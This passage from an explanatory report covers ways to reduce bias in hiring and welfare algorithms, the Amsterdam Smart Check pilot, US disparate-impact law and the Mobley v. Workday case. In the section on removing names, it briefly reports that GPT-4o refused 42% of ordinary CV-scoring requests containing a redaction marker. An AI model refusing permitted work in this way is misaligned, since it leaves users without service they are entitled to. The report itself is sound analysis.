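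A system's output can also influence the judgement of the people who use it. Huang and Hooker report an experiment by Rhue (2024) with software that scores the emotions in photographs of faces. The scores differed systematically between demographic groups, and people who labelled the photographs moved their own ratings towards the software's scores, even after being warned about its limitations. A deployer cannot assume that a human reviewer will correct a biased score, so it should test the final decisions as well as the software's output.

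The consequences of a score depend on how it is used. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives people flagged as high-risk a longer sentence. The average difference in sentence between two groups is then the extra time multiplied by the difference in the shares flagged. If a flag added 12 months, the false-positive rates in the COMPAS data would mean that Black defendants who did not reoffend received sentences about 2.6 months longer on average than White defendants who did not. If flagged people were instead offered help, the same difference in rates would favour Black defendants.

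### What a test can establish

A test can put an upper bound on a particular disparity. For example, Anterior's data support the claim that, in 6,505 cases that nurses had reviewed, the tested version's error rates for women and men differed by less than two percentage points, at the 95% confidence level. This claim specifies the measure, the groups, the size of the gap, the version and the population, so a buyer can see what it covers and ask about the rest. It gives no information about approval rates, Black women specifically or next year's version.

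To keep such a statement checkable, Huang and Hooker recommend fixing the measure, the tolerance and the sample design before looking at the data. They also recommend that the auditor collect all outputs within a short period, record the model version with each one and store the complete dataset. A later auditor could then repeat the test after an update and see whether the limit still holds. Advertising usually leaves out these qualifications, and consumer-protection law determines whether a vendor may do so.

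## What reduces bias once it is found, and how well does it work?

A developer who finds a disparity can change the model's training data, the training method, or how the model's scores are used to make decisions. These changes, called mitigations, usually reduce the targeted disparity on the data the developer already has. They are much less certain to keep it small for new applicants or to avoid increasing other disparities.

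### Reweighing the records

Kamiran and Calders describe several ways to treat data before training a model on it. Developers can drop the protected characteristic, but this fails when other inputs act as proxies for it. They can also change some labels, for example by marking some rejected women as hired, but this puts false records into the data. Reweighing leaves the records unchanged and makes some count more than others in training.

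The documentation for Holistic AI's software library gives the formula for each combination of group and outcome:

weight = expected share / observed share

The expected share is the share of records that a combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated. Suppose a company's records show that it hired 30 of 50 male applicants and 10 of 50 female applicants. Half the applicants are men and the company hired 40% of all applicants, so the expected share of records for hired men is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

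| | Records | Observed share | Expected share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men rejected | 20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 30 |
| Women hired | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 20 |
| Women rejected | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 30 |

In the weighted data, the hiring rate is 40% for both men and women. During training, a mistake about a hired woman now counts three times as much as a mistake about a hired man.

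The weights balance the training records, but they don't guarantee balanced predictions. A model can still score women lower if their CVs less often have the features that go with positive labels in the weighted data. Weights for sex also don't balance the records by age or disability.

### Penalising the gap during training

A developer can instead add the disparity to the quantity that training minimises:

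total = error rate + λ × gap between groups

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to close the gap. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of applicants and has a gap of 20 percentage points, while another is wrong about 12% and has a gap of 5. Training selects the model with the lower total of error rate plus λ times the gap. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.120 and 0.125, so it selects the first model. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.14 and 0.13, so it selects the second. A stricter method is to set a fixed limit on the gap and choose the most accurate model within it.

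Another method trains two models against each other. The main model scores applicants, and a second model, the adversary, predicts each applicant's group from the score. The main model is trained to minimise its own error minus the adversary's error multiplied by a weight λ, so its loss falls when the adversary's predictions get worse. If the adversary does no better than chance, it can't extract information about group from the scores, though a stronger adversary might. A developer who wants equal error rates also gives the adversary the true outcome, so that the scores improve its predictions only if they differ by group among people with the same outcome.

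### Setting a different cut-off for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed how to equalise error rates across groups without retraining the model. They set a separate cut-off for each group on the model's scores.

In an invented example, an employer accepts applicants who score 60 or more, which includes 80% of the qualified applicants in group 1 but a smaller share of those in group 2. If the employer lowers group 2's cut-off to 50, it accepts 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. But the model may be worse at distinguishing qualified from unqualified applicants in group 2, so these cut-offs might accept 10% of unqualified applicants in group 1 and 20% in group 2.

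Equalising both error rates then requires some randomness. The employer could ignore the scores of one in seven applicants from group 1, picked at random, and accept 80% of them by lottery. It would still accept 80% of group 1's qualified applicants, but also 20% of the unqualified ones (6/7 × 10% + 1/7 × 80%). The error rates would match, but only because the employer made worse decisions about group 1, and nobody in group 2 would be better off. A better remedy would be to collect information that predicts group 2's performance more accurately.

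### What a deployer can do with a vendor's system

Reweighing, fairness penalties and adversarial training all require retraining the model, so only the vendor can use them. A deployer can change the cut-offs if the vendor shares the scores and the deployer knows each applicant's group. However, setting separate cut-offs by race or sex treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, which the law may forbid. The retraining methods use group data only while the model is being trained.

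A deployer using a language model that runs on the developer's computers can change the model's instructions and the text sent to it. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, point out that fine-tuning (further training) and internal editing require access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A deployer that runs an open model on its own computers has that access.

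### Training many models and choosing one

Developers can sometimes reduce a disparity just by retraining the model. Training involves random choices, such as which records to use and in what order, so repeated runs produce different models. Two models can be equally accurate overall but wrong about different people, and one may select two groups at more similar rates than the other does. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

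*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find a model with similar accuracy to the first one and a smaller disparity, because the first is unlikely to have the smallest disparity of all the equally accurate models. This makes some improvement likely but does not establish how large it will be. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to argue for searching across different types of model as well as within one type.

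Companies object that the search for a less discriminatory model has no natural end. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping when the expected benefit of one more model is less than the cost of training it. If training costs $500 and the company values each percentage-point reduction in disparity at $50,000, it should stop when it expects another model to reduce the disparity by less than 0.01 percentage points. The company cannot know the expected reduction exactly, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability. The company could show that limit to a court.

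On credit and housing data, Hays and colleagues found that the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny before the tenth. A lender would therefore struggle to claim that a basic search is too expensive, at least for models that are cheap to train. But the stopping rule covers only repeated use of one training procedure. Different inputs or a better label might reduce the disparity much more.

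The winning model may also have won by chance. Suppose a lender trains 60 models that all have a true gap of 10 points, and its test measures each gap with a typical error of 2 points. If these errors are independent, the best-looking model will show a gap of about 5 points on average, but its gap among new applicants will still be 10. Testing all the models on the same people means they share some of the same errors, which reduces this effect, but the lender still needs to measure the winner on data that played no part in choosing it.

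In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe an extreme example, a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid a loan and everyone in the new data. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, yet no lender could use it. They conclude that a court cannot identify a genuine alternative from measured accuracy and disparity alone, and has to judge whether the model would plausibly work for future applicants, which a simpler model is usually more likely to do.

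The same paper proves that finding a model with a smaller disparity at a given level of performance can be computationally intractable in general, but argues that this rarely matters in practice. In its tests, randomly generated alternatives sometimes reduced the disparity on new data without reducing performance. The evidence therefore supports searching for alternatives, but a company that finds none has not shown that its disparity is unavoidable.

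### Instructions not to discriminate

Telling a language model to ignore race and sex is easy, and it worked well in early tests. In their 2023 audit of Claude 2.0, Tamkin and colleagues tried several instructions, including repeated pleas that fairness was "really" important. Two of the most effective were telling the model that discrimination was illegal and asking it to decide as if all protected characteristics had been removed from the profile.

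According to *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, these two instructions reduced the average discrimination score to about 0.15. The score measures a group's advantage in log-odds, and 0.15 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 54%. A model could score well by giving everyone the same answer, so Tamkin and colleagues compared its decisions with and without the instructions. The correlation was about 0.92, so the instructions had not made the model ignore the rest of the application. But the scores varied about as much between writing styles as between instructions, which was an early sign that wording alone could undo the benefit.

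Karvonen and Marks showed that such instructions can fail once the prompt includes details about the employer. Hoffstedde and colleagues found that they can fail even without such details. They converted 60 CVs into the standard Japanese format, made versions of each with 12 male and 12 female names, and asked five models to score them from 1 to 10. CVs scored an average of 0.162 points higher with female names than with male names. When the models were instructed to disregard name and gender, the advantage was 0.137 points, and the reduction was not statistically significant. The preference became somewhat weaker in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stronger in Llama 3.3 70B.

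These gaps are small, and the researchers tried only one instruction. Still, the failure suggests that the instructions in the 2023 audit may not work with other models or for scoring tasks. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried asking for an explanation and adding a statement in favour of diversity, but neither worked consistently. Asking for an explanation also made the models less likely to hire anyone, by 15% when names signalled gender and by 26% when pronouns did.

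Results for disability and dialect are also mixed. Keita and colleagues cite one study in which fairness instructions reduced bias against disabled applicants, and another in which such instructions only hid bias at the surface. An instruction is worth including because it takes little effort to add, but a deployer should assume it has no effect until a test of the full prompt shows otherwise.

### Removing names

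Hoffstedde and colleagues also used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a program that finds personal details in text, to replace each name with a marker. The filter found every name. Removing the names eliminated almost all of the female advantage, cutting it by 0.135 points.

The design guaranteed most of this result, because two CVs that differ only in the name become identical once the name is gone. Any remaining difference is noise. The test confirms that the names caused the gap in this experiment, but it can't show how well removal works on real CVs, which differ in many other ways. The marker also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained it, so an employer that removes names should check that its model still answers.

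In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can still infer an applicant's ethnicity and gender when a CV has no name. They wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and created 4,000 versions by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. They asked models to guess each applicant's group and measured success with F1, a score that reaches 1 when every guess is right. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender.

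Almost all the information about ethnicity came from languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 with all the clues present, and removing hobbies, volunteering and activities made little difference. When the researchers removed languages too, its score fell to 0.130. However, hobbies and activities revealed gender.

These clues also affected the decisions of the 18 models in the study, which tended to favour those associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Hoffstedde and colleagues found the opposite, a preference for women, so removing names could leave a different bias in place rather than simply shrink the original one. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical clues, such as building computers for men and baking for women, and real CVs are often less revealing.

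Some apparent bias in how models judge anonymous CVs may come from the test. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that a common forced-choice format and the order of the CVs together produced a false selection-rate ratio of 0.39 across 41,717 comparisons. Tan and colleagues controlled for order by running every comparison in both orders and allowing ties. They compared each CV with a version that had no section on languages and hobbies, so a model might have preferred the fuller CV. That preference would not explain the differences between groups, since every group's CVs had the section.

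Software that writes CVs may add clues to the applicant's gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen models by having them write German CVs from identical qualifications under different names. It found wording associated with gender in the output of every model family. This wording remains if an employer later deletes the name.

### Further training

Ordinary post-training can increase bias rather than reduce it. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. The models included ten pairs, each made up of the same model before and after post-training. The changes they report imply that post-training raised the advantage of female candidates from about 3% to 13% and that of Black candidates from about 2% to 10%. The penalty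 for disabled candidates grew from about 3% to 8%.

Before post-training, the models barely responded to candidates' qualifications, and this response also grew three- to fivefold. Much of the increase in bias may therefore reflect models learning to take the application into account at all. The influence of gender and race grew slightly faster than that of qualifications, while the influence of disability grew more slowly. Disabled applicants still face the larger penalty.

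Wang and colleagues suspect that the training data explain why disability fared differently. In the safety data for Olmo 3, an open model, examples about how people perceive or treat a group covered disability 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. They did not test this explanation by retraining the model with more balanced data. If they are right, training a model against racial and gender bias may not also reduce bias against disabled applicants.

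Training models to be consistent looks more promising. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details, labelled by whether those details should change the answer. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for each good answer separately. This method also equalises the expected reward across the two prompts when the details should not matter. It made models more consistent on forced-choice tests and preserved the quality of their answers, whereas standard training perpetuated the bias. The labels are essential because some details should change the answer, as when a man and a pregnant woman ask for medical advice.

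### Editing a model's representation of race or sex

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works. Concepts often correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Karvonen and Marks located such directions for race and sex and removed the difference between groups along them:

1. They ran the model on short invented scenarios and averaged its activations for each group, such as men and women.
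2. They subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result, which gave a direction *u* of length 1 that separates the groups.
3. They calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
4. While the model read a real CV, they moved every activation *v* to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

If men average 4 along this direction and women average 0, then *b* is 2, and activations at 3.5 and 0.5 both move to 2. Everything the model represents in other directions stays the same.

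This editing reduced the gaps in all four open models to below 2.5 percentage points, and typically below 1. One of these gaps had been 11 points before editing, when the prompt included details about the employer. The editing also worked when a college affiliation, rather than a name, signalled race, and when the prompt told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in these two tests had reached 7.6 points. The directions came from invented scenarios and still worked on real CVs, so they probably capture something general about how these models represent race and sex.

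Other attempts have been less successful. Karvonen and Marks cite Nguyen and Tan (2025), who reduced racial bias in two small models by only about half and found that their edit transferred poorly between prompts. Karvonen and Marks's own edits targeted only bias between Black and White candidates and between men and women, so their method may not work for bias based on age or disability.

An edit can also improve a model's average stereotype score while making its individual decisions more biased. *DSO* (2025) gives the example of a model that prefers men both as doctors and as nurses. One preference follows the stereotype and the other contradicts it, so they cancel out in the average. The paper found that existing steering methods often reduced this average while increasing the bias within occupations. Deployers should therefore test an edited model on each occupation separately.

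### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model shows what can happen after a bias mitigation passes its test. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on confidential data.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select which welfare applications its investigators should examine. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. An investigation can involve demands for bank statements and home visits. Dutch officials had reason to be careful, because the state had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents in an earlier national scandal over child-care benefits,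 in which it used an algorithm to look for fraud. The government resigned over that scandal in 2021.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. A council representing welfare recipients still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

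The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, counting everyone in the group. It tested the first version on recent applications, which investigators re-examined without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
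| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure (second row), the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality at nearly twice the rate of those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Non-Dutch applicants do better only in the last row. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

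The team then reweighted the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among applications that had not deserved it. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

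Other gaps remained or grew. The team had not tried to correct the difference between men and women. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened this gap, which the city had not tested for. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the table also grew substantially. When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot equalise all these measures, but a better model can still improve several of them at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

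In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. More than half of the training cases had been labelled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. This mismatch probably made the cut-off too low, so a higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but the mismatch does not explain the reversal. Chance could explain part of it. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men, and had wrongly flagged 18.3% of the women and 15% of the men, the rate for women would be 22%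 higher, but *z* would be only about 1.8, which is not statistically significant.

The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the human review during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports also cautions that the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

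Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to improve it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry now lists Smart Check as out of use.

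Amsterdam dropped its biased model and went back to relying on caseworkers, even though its own analysis had found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". His complaint is fair, because stopping a biased model helps applicants only if the alternative is better, and the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on human bias. But the pilot gave the city no good reason to prefer the model, which had failed to reduce unnecessary investigations, its main purpose.

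Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that developers should address the causes of discrimination instead of adding a correction afterwards. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had advised the city, suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A wrong flag from that system would do far less harm to the person flagged.

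### What mitigation costs in accuracy

How much accuracy is lost depends on the method. Choosing among equally accurate models does not reduce accuracy, provided that the test data measure it well. The lottery that equalises both error rates makes decisions worse. Rodolfa and colleagues found negligible losses in several public programmes, which suggests that large losses are not inevitable.

Internal editing can damage abilities unrelated to hiring. When Karvonen and Marks deleted the directions for race and sex, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Moving activations to the midpoint did much less harm. Scores on the MMLU exam fell by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, about 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B, and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B, which dropped from about 73% to 69%.

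In settings where the models had shown no bias, editing changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. These side effects are modest for most of the models, but MMLU does not measure whether a model picks good employees.

An apparent loss of accuracy can even be a gain if the labels are wrong. In the earlier example, a company hired 30 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women. If 20 applicants of each sex were suitable, and the company hired all the suitable men and no unsuitable women, then it hired 10 unsuitable men and rejected 10 suitable women. A model that copies these decisions is 100% accurate when measured against the company's records, but it is right about only 80 of the 100 applicants. A corrected model that selects the 20 suitable men and 20 suitable women is right about everyone, but its accuracy measured against the records is only 80%.

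Likewise, if the health-care algorithm ranked patients by illness instead of cost, it would predict spending less accurately but find the sickest patients more accurately.

If the labels are right and the groups do differ in the outcome, the same correction makes decisions worse. Past decisions alone cannot show whether this is the case. Laufer and colleagues note that a lender usually learns whether someone repays only if it granted the loan, so it has no outcomes for the people it rejected. One way to get these outcomes is to approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would reject and see how many repay.

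## What must deployers test by law, and have required audits worked?

Deployers face two kinds of legal duty. Anti-discrimination law makes them liable for unequal treatment and for unjustified unequal outcomes (disparate impact), whether or not they tested for either. Audit laws require a test but often attach no consequence to a bad result. An employer can therefore comply with an audit law and still lose a discrimination case. Most American employers have no duty to audit, and the federal government now disputes how far their liability for disparate impact extends.

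### The Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact

In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII are constitutional as the agency applies them. On 9 June the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are not.

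The office starts from the rule that the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race but does not guarantee equal outcomes. It argues that nearly every job requirement affects one group more than another, so an employer that can be liable for the difference alone has a reason to balance its hiring by race. It adds that the government may not push employers into discrimination that the government could not practise itself. The office concludes that courts should impose liability only when a disparity points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

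On this reading, plaintiffs would face a higher bar at each step of the three-step test:

- They must show that a specific practice caused the disparity, and allege facts to support this from the start of the case.
- The employer then only has to show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school diplomas are related to the job.
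- The plaintiffs' alternative must work equally well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

These rules would protect many screening models. A model trained to find applicants who resemble successful employees is plausibly connected to the job, even if nobody has checked that it predicts good work. An applicant who found another model with half the disparity could still lose the case if that model was slightly less accurate or cost more to run.

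Parts of this reading fit badly with the law it interprets. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established disparate-impact liability, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. The office now presumes that both kinds of requirement are job-related. It argues that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company's jobs had been rigidly segregated and it introduced the test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts do look suspicious, but the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court based its ruling on the consequences of the requirements.

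The office also takes its standard for alternatives partly from *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, which the Supreme Court decided on 5 June 1989. When Congress amended Title VII in 1991, it returned the law on alternatives to what it was on 4 June 1989, the day before the decision. The office can point to similar language in an earlier opinion, but only four justices supported that opinion, short of a majority.

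Its complaint about paperwork is stronger. The EEOC's guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study of whether a selection procedure predicts performance. Few small employers could produce such a study for software they rent from a vendor.

### What the opinion leaves in place

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's note for employers, says that the opinion binds only the EEOC. The opinion is not a court ruling, and only Congress can amend Title VII. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that applicants can still sue under the statute and under state law. The office also accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, and it expressly does not address disparate-impact claims about age.

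An employer that stopped testing because of the opinion would therefore take a considerable risk. The Justice Department announced that businesses could use tests generally related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII merely because outcomes differ, but a judge in a private lawsuit does not have to agree. Former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

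The EEOC has meanwhile been withdrawing guidance. On 30 June it rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, Husch Blackwell reports. In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In December it also voted 2–1 to stop collecting employers' yearly figures on their workers' race and sex (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Losing these figures matters more for finding employers that may be discriminating than for testing a particular model.

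The Uniform Guidelines were still in effect in June, and the proposed rescission that Law360 reported does not itself repeal them. Repeal would remove the most familiar official method for measuring adverse impact, but plaintiffs could still compare selection rates because their right to sue comes from Title VII.

In credit, too, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending in general. The Fair Housing Act separately covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. Under the proposal, a lender could therefore be liable for the disparate impact of a scoring model in mortgage lending but not for that of the same model in car lending.

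### Can an employer use race or sex to correct a model?

An employer that finds a disparity may be liable if it does nothing, but some corrections are discriminatory themselves. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the leading case. White firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam in New Haven's fire department, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a suit.

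Since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The separate cut-offs that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed as a correction are therefore probably illegal in American hiring, at least if a court treats the model's score as a test result.

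Other corrections use group data without giving two identical applicants different scores. The table shows roughly where they stand.

| Correction | Role of race or sex | Position under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs for each group | Changes the result for an individual | Banned for employment-related tests |
| Discarding results after seeing who passed | Motivates the decision to discard | Unlawful without a strong basis in evidence |
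| Reweighing the training data by group | Shapes the model, which then treats everyone alike | Unsettled |
| Choosing the equally accurate model with the smallest gap | Helps to decide which model everyone faces | Easier to defend before use than after |
| Removing names from CVs | Stops names from affecting the score | Little risk |

*Ricci* itself supports correction at the design stage. The Supreme Court said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. At that stage, no one has a test result to lose. Pauline Kim, a law professor, argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many uses of race in building a model are not disparate treatment.

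The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view, regarding even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. Taken literally, this view would make it risky to choose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models. But the office also accepts the third step of the statutory test, which makes an employer liable for refusing an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity. Congress is very unlikely to have meant to punish employers both for refusing such an alternative and for adopting it.

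Until a court resolves this, an employer is in a better legal position if it compares several models before it uses any of them, applies the chosen one to everyone and keeps evidence that it predicts good work. Changing the model halfway through a hiring round until the numbers look right would weaken its position.

The law also protects white and male applicants. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not need to meet a higher standard to prove disparate treatment. If an employer relied on one of the newer language models that favour women and Black candidates, a rejected white applicant could argue that race had changed the decision.

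### Mobley v. Workday up to the end of 2026

As the EEOC pulls back from enforcing disparate-impact law in hiring, the law's limits depend more on private lawsuits such as Derek Mobley's against Workday. So far, the court in that case has decided whom applicants may sue, under which laws and, provisionally, whether some of them may sue together. It has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

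In 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the applicants to sue Workday as its customers' agent. She compared the company to a benefits administrator in an older case, which calculated pensions from tables that gave men higher payments. She reasoned that the administrator should not escape liability by selling employers an automated system that made the same calculations. The claims of intentional discrimination failed, as BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) notes, citing Reuters.

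According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, the agency theory covers what Workday's own AI does but not screening on criteria that an employer chose. If an employer tells the software to reject everyone without a degree, the employer has to justify that rule. If a model learned to prefer certain colleges, Workday would be responsible, and the employer might be too.

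In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people aged 40 or over could choose to join. Bloomberg Government described the standard for this preliminary step as a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined.

In June 2026, a judge widened the case by rejecting Workday's argument that California's anti-discrimination law did not protect out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs. The judge's reason was that Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. Under California law, an employer's agent can be liable for its own conduct even when the employer is not, according to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. For a company with customers in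 every state, the California claims could matter as much as the federal ones, and the Justice Department's opinion does not affect them.

The same ruling allowed a claim about proxies for disability to proceed. One plaintiff has asthma and has survived cancer, and the complaint alleges that the software can pick up signs of illness such as gaps in employment. Workday challenged only whether the plaintiff was allowed to add the claim, so the judge has not ruled on the theory itself. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it.

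On 14 September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. According to BIN 1230, they cited a Workday witness's testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. These figures measure the size of Workday's business, not how many applications any AI feature scored.

In two filings on 10 November, Workday disputes that the applicants have enough in common. According to Bot Mutiny, the company describes the three disputed features as quite different products. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advertisement, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. To belong to the age collective, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by the AI. Workday says there is no evidence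 that this happened to the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

These are one party's arguments, but they expose a serious weakness in the plaintiffs' position. The plaintiffs lack the records needed to calculate selection rates. Strydom reports that the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data because those records belong to the employers and Workday isn't free to open the accounts that hold them. The applicants can sue the vendor, but hundreds of companies that they have not sued hold the best evidence.

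The hearing on both requests is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, each applicant would have to sue alone, which few people can afford over one lost job. If it loses, the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the software caused a disparity.

Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal. Federal law does not require it to publish those tests. New York City was the first place to require employers to publish something similar.

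### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city. They may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Before using it, they must also post a summary of the audit results on their website and give candidates at least ten business days' notice.

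The required calculation is close to the EEOC's. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the sample median. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for every combination of the two, so the city requires a test for groups such as Black women, which the EEOC leaves optional.

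The median is a poor cut-off for audits of employers that interview only the best candidates. In the earlier example, two groups whose average scores differed by a fifth of a standard deviation had an impact ratio of 0.69 at a strict cut-off. If the groups are the same size, about 54% of one and 46% of the other score above the overall median, so the audit would publish a ratio of 0.85, which is correct but misleading about who gets an interview.

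Other rules also limit what the audit can reveal:

- The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In a sample of 10,000 people, this could remove a group of 199. The summary must still give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate.
- The audit must report how many people's sex or race is unknown, but the city's guidance does not allow the auditor to estimate the missing information from names or addresses.
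- An employer may rely on an audit that used other employers' records if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. Such an audit can hide a disparity at one employer, just as pooling different jobs can.
- The audit does not cover age or disability, two of the main subjects of the Mobley case.

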